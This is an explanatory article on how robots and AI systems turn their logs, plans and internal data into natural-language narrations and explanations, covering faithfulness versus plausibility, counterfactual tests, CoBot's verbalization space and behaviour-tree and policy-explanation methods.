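# Verbalization of robot behaviour: how machines turn their code and internal data into natural language

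## What it means for a machine to put its behaviour into words

In robotics and artificial intelligence, verbalization means converting what a machine did, or what it computed while doing it, into a natural language such as English. The machine may be a delivery robot that reports its route, a self-driving car that gives a reason for braking, or a language model whose internal numbers a second program turns into text. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) introduced the concept to robotics as a counterpart to visualization, and defined it as the process by which a robot "converts its own experience into language". *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) later used the word for summarising a robot's past and answering questions about it.

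People want explanations from machines for much the same reasons that they want them from each other. Two of these reasons, which Sakai and Nagai (2021) take from the psychologist Bertram Malle in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, are to resolve contradictions in what they believe and to maintain relationships. Owners and engineers also want to predict what a robot will do next and to find its faults. The main objection is that people trust a fluent explanation whether or not it is true. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation that does not match a model's actual decision process can create unjustified confidence and hide failures. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of persuasiveness in AI explanations as an ethical issue in its own right. The objection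 may apply especially to robots, since Sakai and Nagai note that people commonly believe a robot will not lie.

### One stop in a corridor

A delivery robot running Nav2, an open-source navigation package, might halt halfway down an office corridor while carrying a parcel. Its laser scanner sweeps the corridor several times a second and returns a list of distances. The list doesn't identify objects, so a trolley in the robot's path appears only as a run of short distances among longer ones.

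The robot also has a map. In the format Rosenthal and colleagues describe, a map is a set of points, each with coordinates, a building and a floor. Edges join the points, and each edge stores a distance and a travel time. Some points also have a label, such as a room number or "kitchen". The trolley is not on the map because somebody parked it there this morning. The plan consists of a start, a finish and an ordered list of points between them, and it does not include a stop. A controller (the program that chooses the robot's actions) uses the plan to compute a speed command many times a second.

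The stop comes from a small separate program that sits between the controller and the wheels. In the configuration that Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* walks through, this program checks two rectangles in front of the robot. The outer one reaches 0.6 metres forward and the inner one 0.4 metres. Four or more laser points inside the outer rectangle cut the speed to 30 percent, and four or more inside the inner rectangle set it to zero. Otherwise the controller's command passes through unchanged. A log of the event, meaning the time-stamped record of readings and commands, might look like this, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second:

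```
14:02:06.9   scan               0.57  0.56  0.56  0.57
14:02:06.9   cmd_vel_smoothed   0.50
14:02:06.9   cmd_vel            0.15
14:02:08.2   scan               0.38  0.37  0.37  0.38
14:02:08.2   cmd_vel_smoothed   0.50
14:02:08.2   cmd_vel            0.00
```

An engineer could reconstruct the stop from these lines, but a visitor would learn nothing from them. At 14:02:08 the controller was still sending 0.50, but the wheels received 0.00 because of how the scan related to a rectangle and to the number 4, both defined in a settings file that is not part of the log.

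The stopping program also doesn't identify what is in the robot's way, though a listener would assume that it does. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* lists the program's inputs: laser scans, clouds of 3D points, sonar and infrared ranges, and grids that mark occupied space. Four points in a rectangle could come from a trolley or from somebody's shoe. If the robot says "I stopped because a person was in my way", no part of the stopping mechanism determined that the obstacle was a person. A camera on the same robot may have detected a person at that moment, but the camera did not cause the stop.

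### What, when, why and why not

A narration tells what happened without giving causes, as in "The robot drove down the corridor and stood still for nine seconds." An explanation tells why something happened or didn't happen, as in "The robot stopped because something stood within 40 centimetres of its front." Han and Norton (2019) make the same distinction in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, a survey of the field, between summarising a robot's activities and giving insight into why it performed them. The two need different evidence. Anyone with the log can check a narration against it. An explanation implies that things would have gone differently without the cause, which a log cannot show because it records only what happened.

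People's questions mix the two. Veloso (2017), in slides about a delivery robot, listed "Which path did you take?", "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?" together. Sakai and Nagai, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, also divide "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". In their example, someone asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers "how come?", while a reply about having a cold drink ready for later that day answers "what for?". For the corridor stop, "how come?" can be answered exactly, in laser points. The answer to "what for?" is to avoid a collision, but that purpose belonged to the engineers who wrote the stopping program, which contains a threshold and no goal.

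Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched short videos or read reports of robots doing housework. Five of their twelve categories cover most of what bears on verbalization:

| Question | Share of all questions | Example from the collection | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you do, and how? | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" | A record of actions and objects |
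| When, and for how long? | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | Time stamps |
| What will you do next? | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | The current plan |
| Why did you, or why didn't you? | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | The cause, and an alternative to set against it |
| What if something goes wrong? | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | A way to work out behaviour in a case that has not occurred |

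Research on explainable robots concentrates on why-questions, yet participants gave these the second-lowest average importance of any category. They rated questions about possible trouble highest. The ranking probably understates how much why-questions matter when a robot has just failed someone. The videos averaged 35 seconds and showed robots doing ordinary chores, and only a few of the text reports included a failure, so participants had little reason to ask why.

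About 28 percent of the why-questions named an alternative, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?". Listeners expect a comparison with an alternative even when they don't name one. "Why did you stop?" in the corridor usually means "why did you stop instead of driving round?". The laser threshold explains why the robot stopped, but a full answer would add that the planner had not produced a detour.

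### Recording, selecting, grounding and phrasing

Every system that turns behaviour into language has to record data, select the relevant part, match words to it and phrase the result for its audience.

Recording everything a robot does produces a large volume of data. Han and Norton cite a robot called HERB that typically produced 0.1 gigabytes a minute, or 48 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, and 0.5 gigabytes a minute at peaks. If engineers store everything, the disk fills and new data overwrite old, but storing only a selection requires them to guess in advance what people will ask. Ordinary software logs also leave related items unlinked, like the laser scan and the settings file in the corridor example. Gaps in the record matter more now that language models write the answers. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a model without the relevant data may confabulate, producing a fluent,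 specific statement that is false.

Selecting what to report from a log is hard because nothing marks a line as relevant. Battery voltage and wheel temperature appear next to the scan that caused the robot to stop. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested how selection affects explanations. They staged 20 situations with a home-assistance robot, including blocked paths and a robot still plugged into its charger, and put 180 questions to each of three explanation systems. The first gave all the logs to a single language model. Its answers named the root cause in 73 percent of cases and included something false in 28 percent. The HEXAR system picked the relevant software module, such as navigation or task planning, and passed the question to an explainer built for that module. Its answers named the cause in 97 percent of cases and included something false in 7 percent. The third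 system ran every module's explainer and merged the results. Its answers named the cause in 92 percent of cases but included something false in 32 percent. When the robot was on its charger, for instance, the merged answer gave the right cause but added a planning mistake that had never happened. Irrelevant material appears to have put errors into the answers as well as making them longer. The experiment covered only one robot, and three of the paper's own authors marked the answers, though they did not know which system had produced each one.

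Selection also includes deciding which actions to explain. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) bases this decision on surprise. For each action, the program keeps a set of actions that a person would expect just before it. If the robot's previous action is not in the set, the program triggers an explanation and adds it to the set, so that the same sequence does not trigger another explanation.

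Grounding means tying a word to the data that make it true. A scan contains numbers such as 0.38, not words such as "near". A programmer can either write a predicate, which is a yes-or-no test with a phrase attached, such as "nearer than half a metre", or let a language model choose the word. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a language model with a four-legged guide robot in a hallway. A detection program supplied the type, distance and direction of each object, the planner supplied the points ahead on the route, and the language model turned both into remarks such as "Chair left 1.7m away". The two blind or visually impaired participants and most of the ten sighted ones, who wore eye masks, preferred words like "near", because exact distances are hard to picture while walking. A few sighted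 participants wanted the distance in metres. The model also announced turns that did not exist, although its inputs included the planned route, so putting the right data in the prompt evidently does not ensure that the sentence is tied to them.

Phrasing depends on who is listening. When a robot arm fails to grasp something, Han and Norton would have it give one of two true explanations. An expert would hear "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found" (no set of joint angles puts the hand in the right place), and a bystander would hear "I could not reach the object". Tone also conveys information, sometimes more than the data support. Both visually impaired participants in the guide-robot trial said they trusted the robot because of its definite tone; one remarked that "it wasn't guessing". But the language model received no measure of the detector's certainty, so the robot's tone could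 not have reflected how certain the detector was.

### Behaviour that no line of code states

For the corridor stop, at least, a reader can consult the settings file. It contains the line `min_points: 4`, and anyone who changes the 4 can see the robot behave differently.

A neural network trained on recordings of people steering the robot could replace the stopping program, and the robot might still stop in front of the trolley. The network's file contains a very large number of weights, but no rectangle and nothing that corresponds to the 4. The network may respond to obstacles, or it may respond to dark floor because the trolleys in the training recordings always stood on a dark patch. The robot would behave the same way in this corridor in either case.

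Engineers can record every activation in such a network, meaning the numbers that each layer computes while it processes an input. The difficulty then lies in selecting and grounding, because thousands of numbers each contribute a little and none has a name. Love and colleagues use this point to argue for robots built from separate modules, where intermediate results such as a planned path already mean something to a person. A network that turns sensor data almost directly into motor signals has no such intermediate results. Reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by reward, adds another difficulty. Sakai and Nagai observe that making the learned policy transparent shows which action goes with which situation, and the only reason the machine can then give is that the action should maximise its total reward. Because that reason is the same for every action, it doesn't explain why the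 machine chose a particular one.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse: plausibility, which means that people find it convincing, and faithfulness, which means that it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision.

A hallway robot built by Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025), described in *Trust Through Transparency*, shows how little a robot's explanation can depend on the process that controls its movement. One program captioned the camera image, and another computed a heat map of the image regions that influenced the caption. A language model received the caption and a summary of the heat map, with instructions to begin "I see" and end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". The robot spoke the resulting sentence. The language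 model did not receive the planned path or the controller's commands, so any next move it described was a guess consistent with the image. The module worked the same way during test drives under manual control. Yet after the autonomous runs, 73.3 percent of the 30 participants agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the robot's decisions.

The participants had no way of telling whether the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the machine and would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with answers that people have labelled correct, since such labels record what people think the machine should do. This was the other check that Sotomi and colleagues ran, finding 82 percent agreement over 196 images. Improved performance by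 users is also weak evidence that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the right answers, but every highlight would still be a false claim about how the system worked.

### The counterfactual test

Engineers can measure faithfulness with an experiment in which they change the supposed cause, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. A robot's policy π is the rule that maps each situation *s* to an action *a* = π(*s*). The explanation "*a* because *X* was *x*" implies that π would give a different action if *X* had a suitable different value. In the corridor example, an engineer can delete the trolley's points from the recorded scan and run the stopping program again. The command returns to 0.50, so "because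 of the trolley" passes the test. Deleting the camera's detection of a person leaves the command at zero, so "because of a person" fails.

Love and colleagues build one of their explainers around this form, so its answers give both the cause and the change that would have led to success. For text classifiers, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version called erasure, in which removing the words that an explanation marks as important should change the decision, while removing unimportant words should not.

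The same logic applies when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Project Ariadne* (2026) models the answer as a function of the question and the reasoning steps, replaces step *k* with a contradictory one, written do(*s*ₖ = *s*′ₖ), and reruns everything after it. If the answer does not change, it did not depend on that step. *RFEval* (2026) adds contrary reasoning and checks whether the model's further reasoning or its answer shifts. It presents this check as a practical substitute for a definition of faithfulness, which it says researchers have not agreed on. Both methods test whether the text influenced the answer, but not whether the text describes everything else that did.

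The test can also mislead. Suppose the trolley puts six points in the inner rectangle and a shoe beside it puts in four. Deleting either leaves at least four points, so the robot still stops, and a tester who removes one thing at a time will conclude that neither mattered. A learned network may also react to the edit itself, because the edited scan may resemble nothing in its training data. It must also be possible for the explanation to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for a check that the explaining program could not have adapted to during training. It cites the finding that some methods produce the same explanation even after someone scrambles the model's weights, which means that they explain nothing about the model. An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others, so faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg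 also hold.

### Programs that answered "why" before robots did

Around 1970 Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks and pyramids around a table in response to typed English commands. To carry out a command, it built a tree of goals. For example, to stack one block on another it had to clear the lower block, and to clear that block it had to lift off a pyramid. When asked why it had picked up the pyramid, SHRDLU looked up the goal one level above. If the user kept asking why, it moved up the tree until it reached the original command and answered that the user had asked it to. These explanations were faithful by construction, because SHRDLU took them from the same tree it used to move its simulated arm. Grounding was easy because there were only a few toy objects, and Winograd had provided a word for each.

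MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. When it asked a doctor for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to read, in English, the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. William Clancey found a limit to these explanations when he tried to use MYCIN for teaching. One rule blocked tetracycline for children under eight, but the program didn't include the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in growing teeth and bones. MYCIN could reach the right prescription without it. The reason for the 0.4-metre rectangle in the corridor is likewise missing from the robot's program.

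W. Lewis Johnson's Debrief (1994) explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions after a mission. For each decision, it recalled the situation the pilot had faced, reran the decision, and then altered features of the situation to find which ones changed the outcome. Debrief used the results of this counterfactual test as its explanation, while later researchers mostly use the test to check explanations. The method required a decision process that the program could rerun on a remembered situation.

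Programs that commented on simulated robot football followed in the late 1990s, but they described a match from the outside. As late as 2016, Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no robot that narrated its own plans and sensor data in plain English. According to *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024), early systems filled in sentence templates or used hand-built grammatical structures, and researchers later began to have large language models read the robot's logs and write the account. This allowed systems to answer a far wider range of questions, but tied the answers less closely to recorded data than SHRDLU's were, because a language model can produce an answer to nearly any question about a robot, even when the robot recorded nothing relevant.

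## CoBot: a delivery robot that recounts its route

The CoBots are four robots on wheels that carried mail and escorted visitors through office buildings at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Veloso reports in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (2017), a set of slides with four papers attached, that they had driven more than 1,200 kilometres there by the start of 2017. During one long trial they averaged about 8 kilometres between operator interventions, so nobody was watching them on most trips. When a CoBot arrived at an office door, the person inside could find out how it had got there only by reading its log.

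*Verbalization*, a 2016 paper by the same group, begins with the people who might ask the robot about its route. A researcher looking for a fault wants the whole path in detail. Someone who walked beside the robot may want its speed and distance, and an office worker may want to know why it was late. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso concluded that no single text would suit all of them, so they wrote a program that can describe one route in many ways.

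### Three settings, 36 kinds of text

The program has three settings, which together make up what the paper calls the verbalization space. Abstraction sets the vocabulary, in four levels from raw coordinates to the names of rooms and corridors. Locality sets whether the description covers the whole route, one region such as a floor, or the surroundings of a single landmark. Specificity sets the amount of detail. A "general picture" describes the route as a whole, a "summary" describes each floor, and a "detailed narrative" describes every stretch between two points. With four levels of abstraction and three options for each of the other settings, there are 36 combinations.

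Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, a master's thesis, sets out what the robot reports at each combination. For a whole route, the two extremes of specificity look like this:

| Abstraction | General picture | Detailed narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: coordinates | Start and finish | Start and finish, with a time for each stretch |
| Level 2: measurements | Total distance and time | The angle of each turn, with a distance and time for each stretch |
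| Level 3: turns | Total distance and time | Left or right at each turn, with a distance for each stretch |
| Level 4: landmarks | First and last landmark | Every landmark along the way |

In practice there are fewer than 36 different texts, because the general picture contains the same information at levels 2 and 3, and the summary is identical to the general picture when the route stays on one floor.

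### From office 3201 to office 7416

The paper's example is a trip from office 3201, on the third floor of the Gates building, to office 7416, on the seventh. The program starts from the planned route and the labelled map. The map lists room numbers, room types, and which points belong to each corridor and to the bridges between buildings.

Suppose a researcher asks for landmarks, the whole route and full detail. The program first loads the vocabulary for level 4. It then labels each point on the route with the room, corridor or bridge shown on the map. Next it would cut any part of the route outside the requested area, but this request covers the whole route. The program then merges neighbouring points with the same label, which reduces a long list of coordinates to seven segments. For each segment it picks a template, a hand-written sentence with a gap, and fills in the label. Some templates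 offer a choice of verbs, such as "visited" or "passed", and the program picks one at random to make the text less repetitive.

| Label on the segment | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Office-3201 | I started from office 3201 |
| Corridor-3200 | I went through the 3200 corridor |
| Elevator | I took the elevator to the seventh floor |
| Bridge-7 | I took the 7th floor bridge |
| Kitchen-71 | I passed the kitchen |
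| Corridor-7400 | I went through the 7400 corridor |
| Office-7416 | I reached office 7416 |

Finally the program joins the seven sentences with the word "then", and the result is the long version.

Someone who joined the robot on the seventh floor might want to know how far they walked together. For this short version, the settings are now level 2, one region and the general picture. The program attaches distances to the route, discards the third floor, treats the rest as one segment and fills in one template: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

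Both versions leave out things that a person on the same trip would probably mention. CoBots have no arms, so they ask passers-by to press the elevator buttons, and their task plans include a separate step for this, but "I took the elevator" omits the helper. The past tense can also mislead, because Rosenthal and colleagues put planned and completed routes through the same algorithm without distinguishing future from past. CoBots change course when a hallway is blocked, and if the program received the original plan after such a detour, it would describe a corridor the robot had never entered.

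To test the program, Rosenthal and colleagues generated 24 random routes in the Gates building, half of them on a single floor. They ran the program on each route at all 36 settings, which produced 864 texts, and counted the words and numbers in each text. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words depending on the level of abstraction, summaries 14 to 21, and general pictures 10 to 18. Most of the landmark texts contained no numbers, but the detailed ones included office numbers.

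These counts show that the settings change the text, which was almost certain in advance because a program writes more when it describes every stretch of a route than when it sums up the route in a single phrase. The test could not measure accuracy because it used plans, with no actual drives to compare them with. The researchers also did not ask listeners whether the texts were useful.

### Asking for more or less

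An office worker is unlikely to request "level 4, global, detailed narrative". In a later 2016 paper, one of those Veloso attached to the slides, Perera, Selvaraj, Rosenthal and Veloso studied how people would phrase such requests. They recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine that a CoBot had just reached their office. Each person completed twelve rounds, writing a request for an account of the route, reading a sample answer and then writing a second request for something different. Each question prompted a request at one end of one setting, such as a thorough or a brief account, so the 2,400 requests came with labels.

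The researchers used these requests to train programs to guess each request's label from its words. There were six labels, a high and a low end for each setting. The best program was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random guessing.

In a demonstration, a user asked a CoBot exactly how it had got to office 7501. The word "exactly" suggests detail, so the robot described its trip from office 7717 with a time for each part. When the user asked only about the open area, the robot described only the stretch near area 730. The user then asked it to rephrase this in terms of what it had computed, and it gave coordinates.

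The middle answer mistakenly includes the words "I started from office 7407", although the trip had begun at 7717. When the program shortens a route, the first remaining point becomes the start, and the template for a start has only one wording. The answer opens with "Near open area 730", which may have been enough to tell some listeners that it covered only part of the trip.

Seven people then tried the system with the robot. The researchers explained the three settings to them, gave them a description of a route and told them in which direction to change the description. In 84 exchanges, the program identified the requested change 46 times, or 55 percent. The survey's questions may have suggested words that people then used in their answers, which could explain the drop from 73 percent. The question about locality, for instance, mentioned the elevator.

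The paper counts 54 of the 84 exchanges, or 64 percent, as successes. These include eight in which the program misread the instruction but the user was satisfied, and eight in which the program got the label right but the user said the new text did not match expectations. Users judged that 40 texts matched their expectations, 12 almost matched and 32 did not. Unlike the word counts, this trial involved listeners, but they judged only whether the text fitted their request, so its accuracy as an account of the route remained untested.

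### Where the labels come from

Every landmark in these narratives comes from a map that somebody labelled by hand. Selvaraj argues that hand labelling is impractical for large buildings, or for a robot that moves between buildings, and proposes that programs do it instead. Some labels need only a threshold. For example, a program could label a speed "fast" if it is above a value taken from the robot's earlier trips.

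Selvaraj tried a harder case, identifying the floor number. A CoBot leaving an elevator often had to ask people nearby which floor it was on. Getting the floor wrong would also spoil the narrative, because each floor has its own map and every later landmark would come from the wrong map. Selvaraj trained a neural network on photographs taken just outside the elevator on six floors, using three pictures per floor for training and two to check progress. The network identified the floor correctly in all 30 test pictures. The pictures came from the same spots at similar times of day, and Selvaraj did not consider the effect of people walking through the scene, so the network might be less accurate in a crowded corridor in the evening.

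The thesis also adds a reason to the floor label. One program computes a heat map of the pixels the network's answer is most sensitive to. A separate object detector names objects it finds in the picture. Selvaraj's program keeps an object if more than half of its bounding box lies in the highlighted area and the same object appeared in the same part of the training pictures for that floor. A template turns the remaining objects into a sentence. For one picture of the sixth floor, the reason was "because I see pot at right bottom and sofa at right bottom".

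This sentence is phrased as an explanation, and some of the evidence for it is good. Selvaraj blurred pictures of the floors, restored only the quarter of the pixels that the heat map ranked highest, and measured how much of the network's lost confidence came back. With the kind of heat map used for the explanations, 61 percent came back, but only 31 percent did when the remaining pixels were black instead of blurred. The highlighted areas therefore influenced the network, although the measured size of the influence depends on what replaces the rest of the picture. The evidence for the word "sofa" is much weaker. The network never received the detector's list of objects, and it may have responded to the carpet or the wall beside the sofa. Removing the sofa from the picture and running the network again would have tested this directly.

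### A robot with hands

In 2017, Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended the method to ARMAR-III, a two-armed robot in a kitchen at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. Handling objects requires a more detailed record than driving does. A program monitors the robot's plan and sensors and logs each significant event. The record has three layers: tasks such as preparing a salad, planned actions such as pouring, and the small movements that make up an action. Users choose the layer, abstraction and specificity of the account, and can restrict it to a certain time or object.

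The system turns coordinates into places by finding the nearest item on its maps. One map holds fixed furniture, another holds marks such as a table corner, and a third records where movable objects are at a given time. For example, a base position of (3409.55, 7100.15) becomes "near sideboard".

Verbs also need grounding. The log gets a "grasp" entry when the finger joints bend by more than a set amount in the closing direction, and a template then produces "I grasped vitaliscereal", using the map's name for a box of cereal. As the paper describes it, the test checks only the fingers, so a hand that closed on air beside the box would also pass, and the robot would wrongly report that it had grasped the box. The evaluation could not have exposed this problem, because Zhu and colleagues ran it in a simulator that carried out every movement without failure. They also did not test the narratives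 on listeners.

The sample texts show how much the choice of layer matters. At the level of planned actions, the robot's account includes "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand". At the level of small movements, it gives the distance a hand travelled as 44.345375 millimetres, because the template copies the number it receives and has no rule for rounding.

### Which sentences to say first

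The CoBot and ARMAR-III programs narrate events in the order in which they happen. This seems natural, but it can be a slow way to inform somebody. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose sentences by how much each would change what the listener believes. Their program keeps an estimate of the probability *P* that the listener gives to each possible plan. If π is the robot's actual plan, including the goal and beliefs behind it, then the value of saying *o* is the information gain

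*IG*(*o*) = log *P*(π | *o*) − log *P*(π).

If a listener considers four plans equally likely, *P*(π) is 1/4. "I will navigate to the central corridor" fits all four plans, so the probability stays at 1/4 and the gain is zero. A sentence that fits only the actual plan and one other raises the probability to 1/2, which is a gain of one bit with a base-2 logarithm. A sentence that fits only the actual plan raises it to 1, a gain of two bits. A sentence about an action that is not in the plan makes the probability of π zero and the gain minus infinity, so the program never selects it.

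Ten people tested the method on a screen, in scenarios about a warehouse robot that had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Sentences from the plan appeared one more at a time, and after each addition the participants guessed which of three goals the robot had. The orders compare as follows, with the opening sentences taken from one of the plans:

| Order | First two sentences | Share of the plan needed for about 85 percent correct guesses |
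|---|---|---|
| Most informative first | Grab a red circle; grab a blue cube | 20 percent, about two sentences |
| Last action first | Exit from the bottom door; navigate to the right corridor | About half |
| Plan order | Navigate to the central corridor; reach the warehouse doors | Almost all |

Plan order did worst, and Persiani and Hellström note that it is the order most commonly proposed in research. The comparison probably overstates the problem for a robot like CoBot, because the participants had to guess a goal, and goals tend to become clear at the end of a plan. Someone in office 7416 already knows where the robot was going, so by the same formula "I reached office 7416" would have no value for that person, but mentioning the starting point or a detour might be very useful. The method also depends on a reasonable estimate of what the listener knows. The experiment assumed that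 people knew the robot's possible actions and goals, which a visitor in a corridor probably wouldn't.

Putting the most informative sentences first also hides the sequence of events from the listener, and in the plan shown above, the list ends with the same remark about the warehouse doors three times. To address this, Persiani and Hellström's algorithm selects a fixed number of sentences and puts them back into plan order before the robot says them.

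### What templates guarantee

CoBot's landmark descriptions need only five templates, and an engineer can read them all before the robot runs. The gaps in the templates accept only labels from the map, so the program cannot mention a kitchen that is missing from the map, whereas the language model in the guide-robot trial announced turns that did not exist. If a sentence is false, the engineer can trace it to one template and one piece of data. In *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, Perera and Veloso (2018) also gave listeners some means of checking what the robot said. Their CoBot answered questions by filtering its log files and running an operation on the result, and its "checkable answers" included an account of that computation.

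The guarantee covers only the step from data to words. If the floor is wrong, the plan is out of date or the hand is empty, the template still produces a fluent sentence with no sign of doubt.

Templates also limit a robot to describing events that somebody foresaw. CoBot's five templates have no wording for waiting at a blocked door or for thanking the person who pressed the button. Programmers can add more templates, but fixed wording may still communicate poorly. In *CoRI*, a study of robots that help people with bathing, shaving and feeding, 16 participants understood the robot's intentions better from statements written by a vision-language model than from scripted ones. Later systems that narrate robot recordings also use language models to write the text.

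None of the 36 settings produces an explanation for the office worker who wanted to know why the robot was late, although Rosenthal and colleagues use that question to motivate their work. Every text they produce is a narration of the route, and a larger vocabulary would not change that. Selvaraj illustrates the difference between narrating and explaining with a robot that came by Fifth Avenue "because it was the shortest path". A template could easily include those words, but the program would have no grounds for them, because its input contains only the route the planner chose, without the rejected routes or their lengths. To support the claim, an engineer would have to keep those alternatives, or lengthen the chosen corridor on the map and see whether the planner switches to another.

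A robot's route may also not show why it was delayed. When one CoBot finds a hallway blocked, it informs the others, and the scheduling software sends them another way. The narrative then lists the corridors of the longer route but doesn't explain the change, because the reason is in messages between machines, which the narrating program never reads. An answer to "why didn't you take the usual corridor?" has to come from the software that made the decision.

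## Control programs that answer questions and speak their plans aloud

The obvious place to look for a robot's reasons is the program that chose its action. Suppose a robot arm beside a conveyor belt runs these lines:

```
if belt_running and part_detected:
    inspect_part()
else:
    wait()
```

The code shows what the arm could do in every case it distinguishes, but not why the arm stayed still at ten past two while a part went by. The belt signal may have been off, the camera may have missed the part, or both may have happened. Explaining that failure requires the values of the two variables at that moment, which are in the log. The log would show `part_detected = false` next to a wait, but the rule that connects the two is only in the code.

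Real control programs are also much longer than four lines. Hayes and Shah point out in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017) that people who can inspect a robot's code may still gain no useful insight into its behaviour, particularly when statistical methods encode the policy. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson say in *Robot transparency* (2017) that even designers have trouble working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them.

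### Behaviour trees and language models

Some engineers write control programs in a form that is easier to read, called a behaviour tree. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes its two kinds of node. Execution nodes are actions and conditions, and control-flow nodes decide which of them run. A "sequence" runs its branches in order and fails if one of them fails, while a "fallback" tries its branches in order until one succeeds. Part of a delivery robot's tree might look like this:

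```
sequence: deliver parcel
    fallback: reach the office
        action: drive down the usual corridor
        action: drive round by the other corridor
    action: announce arrival
```

The tree's layout is enough to answer some questions. The robot can answer "Why are you driving down this corridor?" by looking one level up, to "reach the office", much as SHRDLU found its reasons by climbing a tree of goals. The fallback also shows that the robot takes the other corridor only when the usual one fails. But the tree looks the same whether or not the usual corridor was clear today, so to explain today's trip the robot also needs a record of which nodes ran and which of them failed.

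A language model can easily turn such a tree into a paragraph, because programmers usually name the nodes in English. Any errors in the names carry over into the paragraph. If someone had named the corridor robot's stopping test `person_ahead`, a model given only the tree would write that the robot stops for people, although the test counts laser points.

Most recent work with language models goes in the other direction, from a person's words to a tree. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) traces the change from early systems that filled in fixed tree templates to models that write whole executable trees, and itself generates trees from images. *CommandSwarm* generates them for groups of robots. Trees are attractive partly because ordinary software can parse them and reject any that break the syntax or call for an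 action the robots don't have. That check can't catch a valid tree that does something the person didn't ask for, so the person has to see the program in a form they can follow.

*SHRIMP* (2026) tested how much this helps. Participants told a robot in words to set a table, prepare a snack and clean up. In one condition they saw the plan as a list of the robot's basic steps and could edit it, and in another they saw no plan. They rated the version with the plan as more transparent (p = 0.026), and 19 of them said that seeing the steps helped them understand it. Some used the list to find where the robot's plan differed from what they had meant, and then reworded the request. Without the list, one participant felt "confused about how to make the prompt". The comparison didn't separate seeing the plan from being able to edit it, which may lead people to study it more closely, and the ratings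 measure how well people felt they understood. Still, how participants used the list suggests that they learned something real about the plan, although a list of planned steps doesn't show why a step later failed.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) explains decisions a robot has already made. It builds a causal model from the behaviour tree's structure and searches for changes, including changes at earlier moments, that would have led to a different decision. Like Johnson's Debrief, it uses the counterfactual test to produce its explanations. The method requires a behaviour tree, which many controllers don't have.

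### Watching a program to find out when it acts

Hayes and Shah's method works with almost any controller because it learns mainly from watching the program run. A programmer first adds short annotations to mark the functions that count as actions, such as `inspect_part`, and the variables that describe the robot's situation. The control logic stays the same. Whenever the program calls a marked function, the system records the call and the values of the marked variables.

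The system builds a graph from these records. Each node is a state, meaning one combination of values, and each edge is an action that led from one state to another. The graph also records how often each action had each result. It therefore describes what the program did in the situations the program encountered, whether the choices came from if-statements or from a neural network.

The programmer also supplies the predicates that tie phrases to these values. The system recognises a few forms of question, such as "When do you ...?", "What do you do when ...?" and "Why didn't you ...?". To answer the first kind, it collects all the states in which the robot took the action and looks for the shortest combination of predicates that covers those states and no others.

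For the conveyor-belt robot, let *C*₁ be "the belt is running" and *C*₂ be "I detect a part". One shift might leave this record:

| Belt running (*C*₁) | Part detected (*C*₂) | What the arm did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Inspected |
| Yes | No | Waited |
| No | No | Waited |
| No | Yes | Never occurred |

Asked when it waits, the robot could list both observed cases: when the belt is running and it detects no part, or when the belt is not running and it detects no part. Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of "and", "or" and "not", shortens this:

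(*C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂) ∨ (¬*C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂) = (*C*₁ ∨ ¬*C*₁) ∧ ¬*C*₂ = ¬*C*₂

The belt is always either running or not, so *C*₁ drops out, and the robot can answer "I wait when I don't detect a part."

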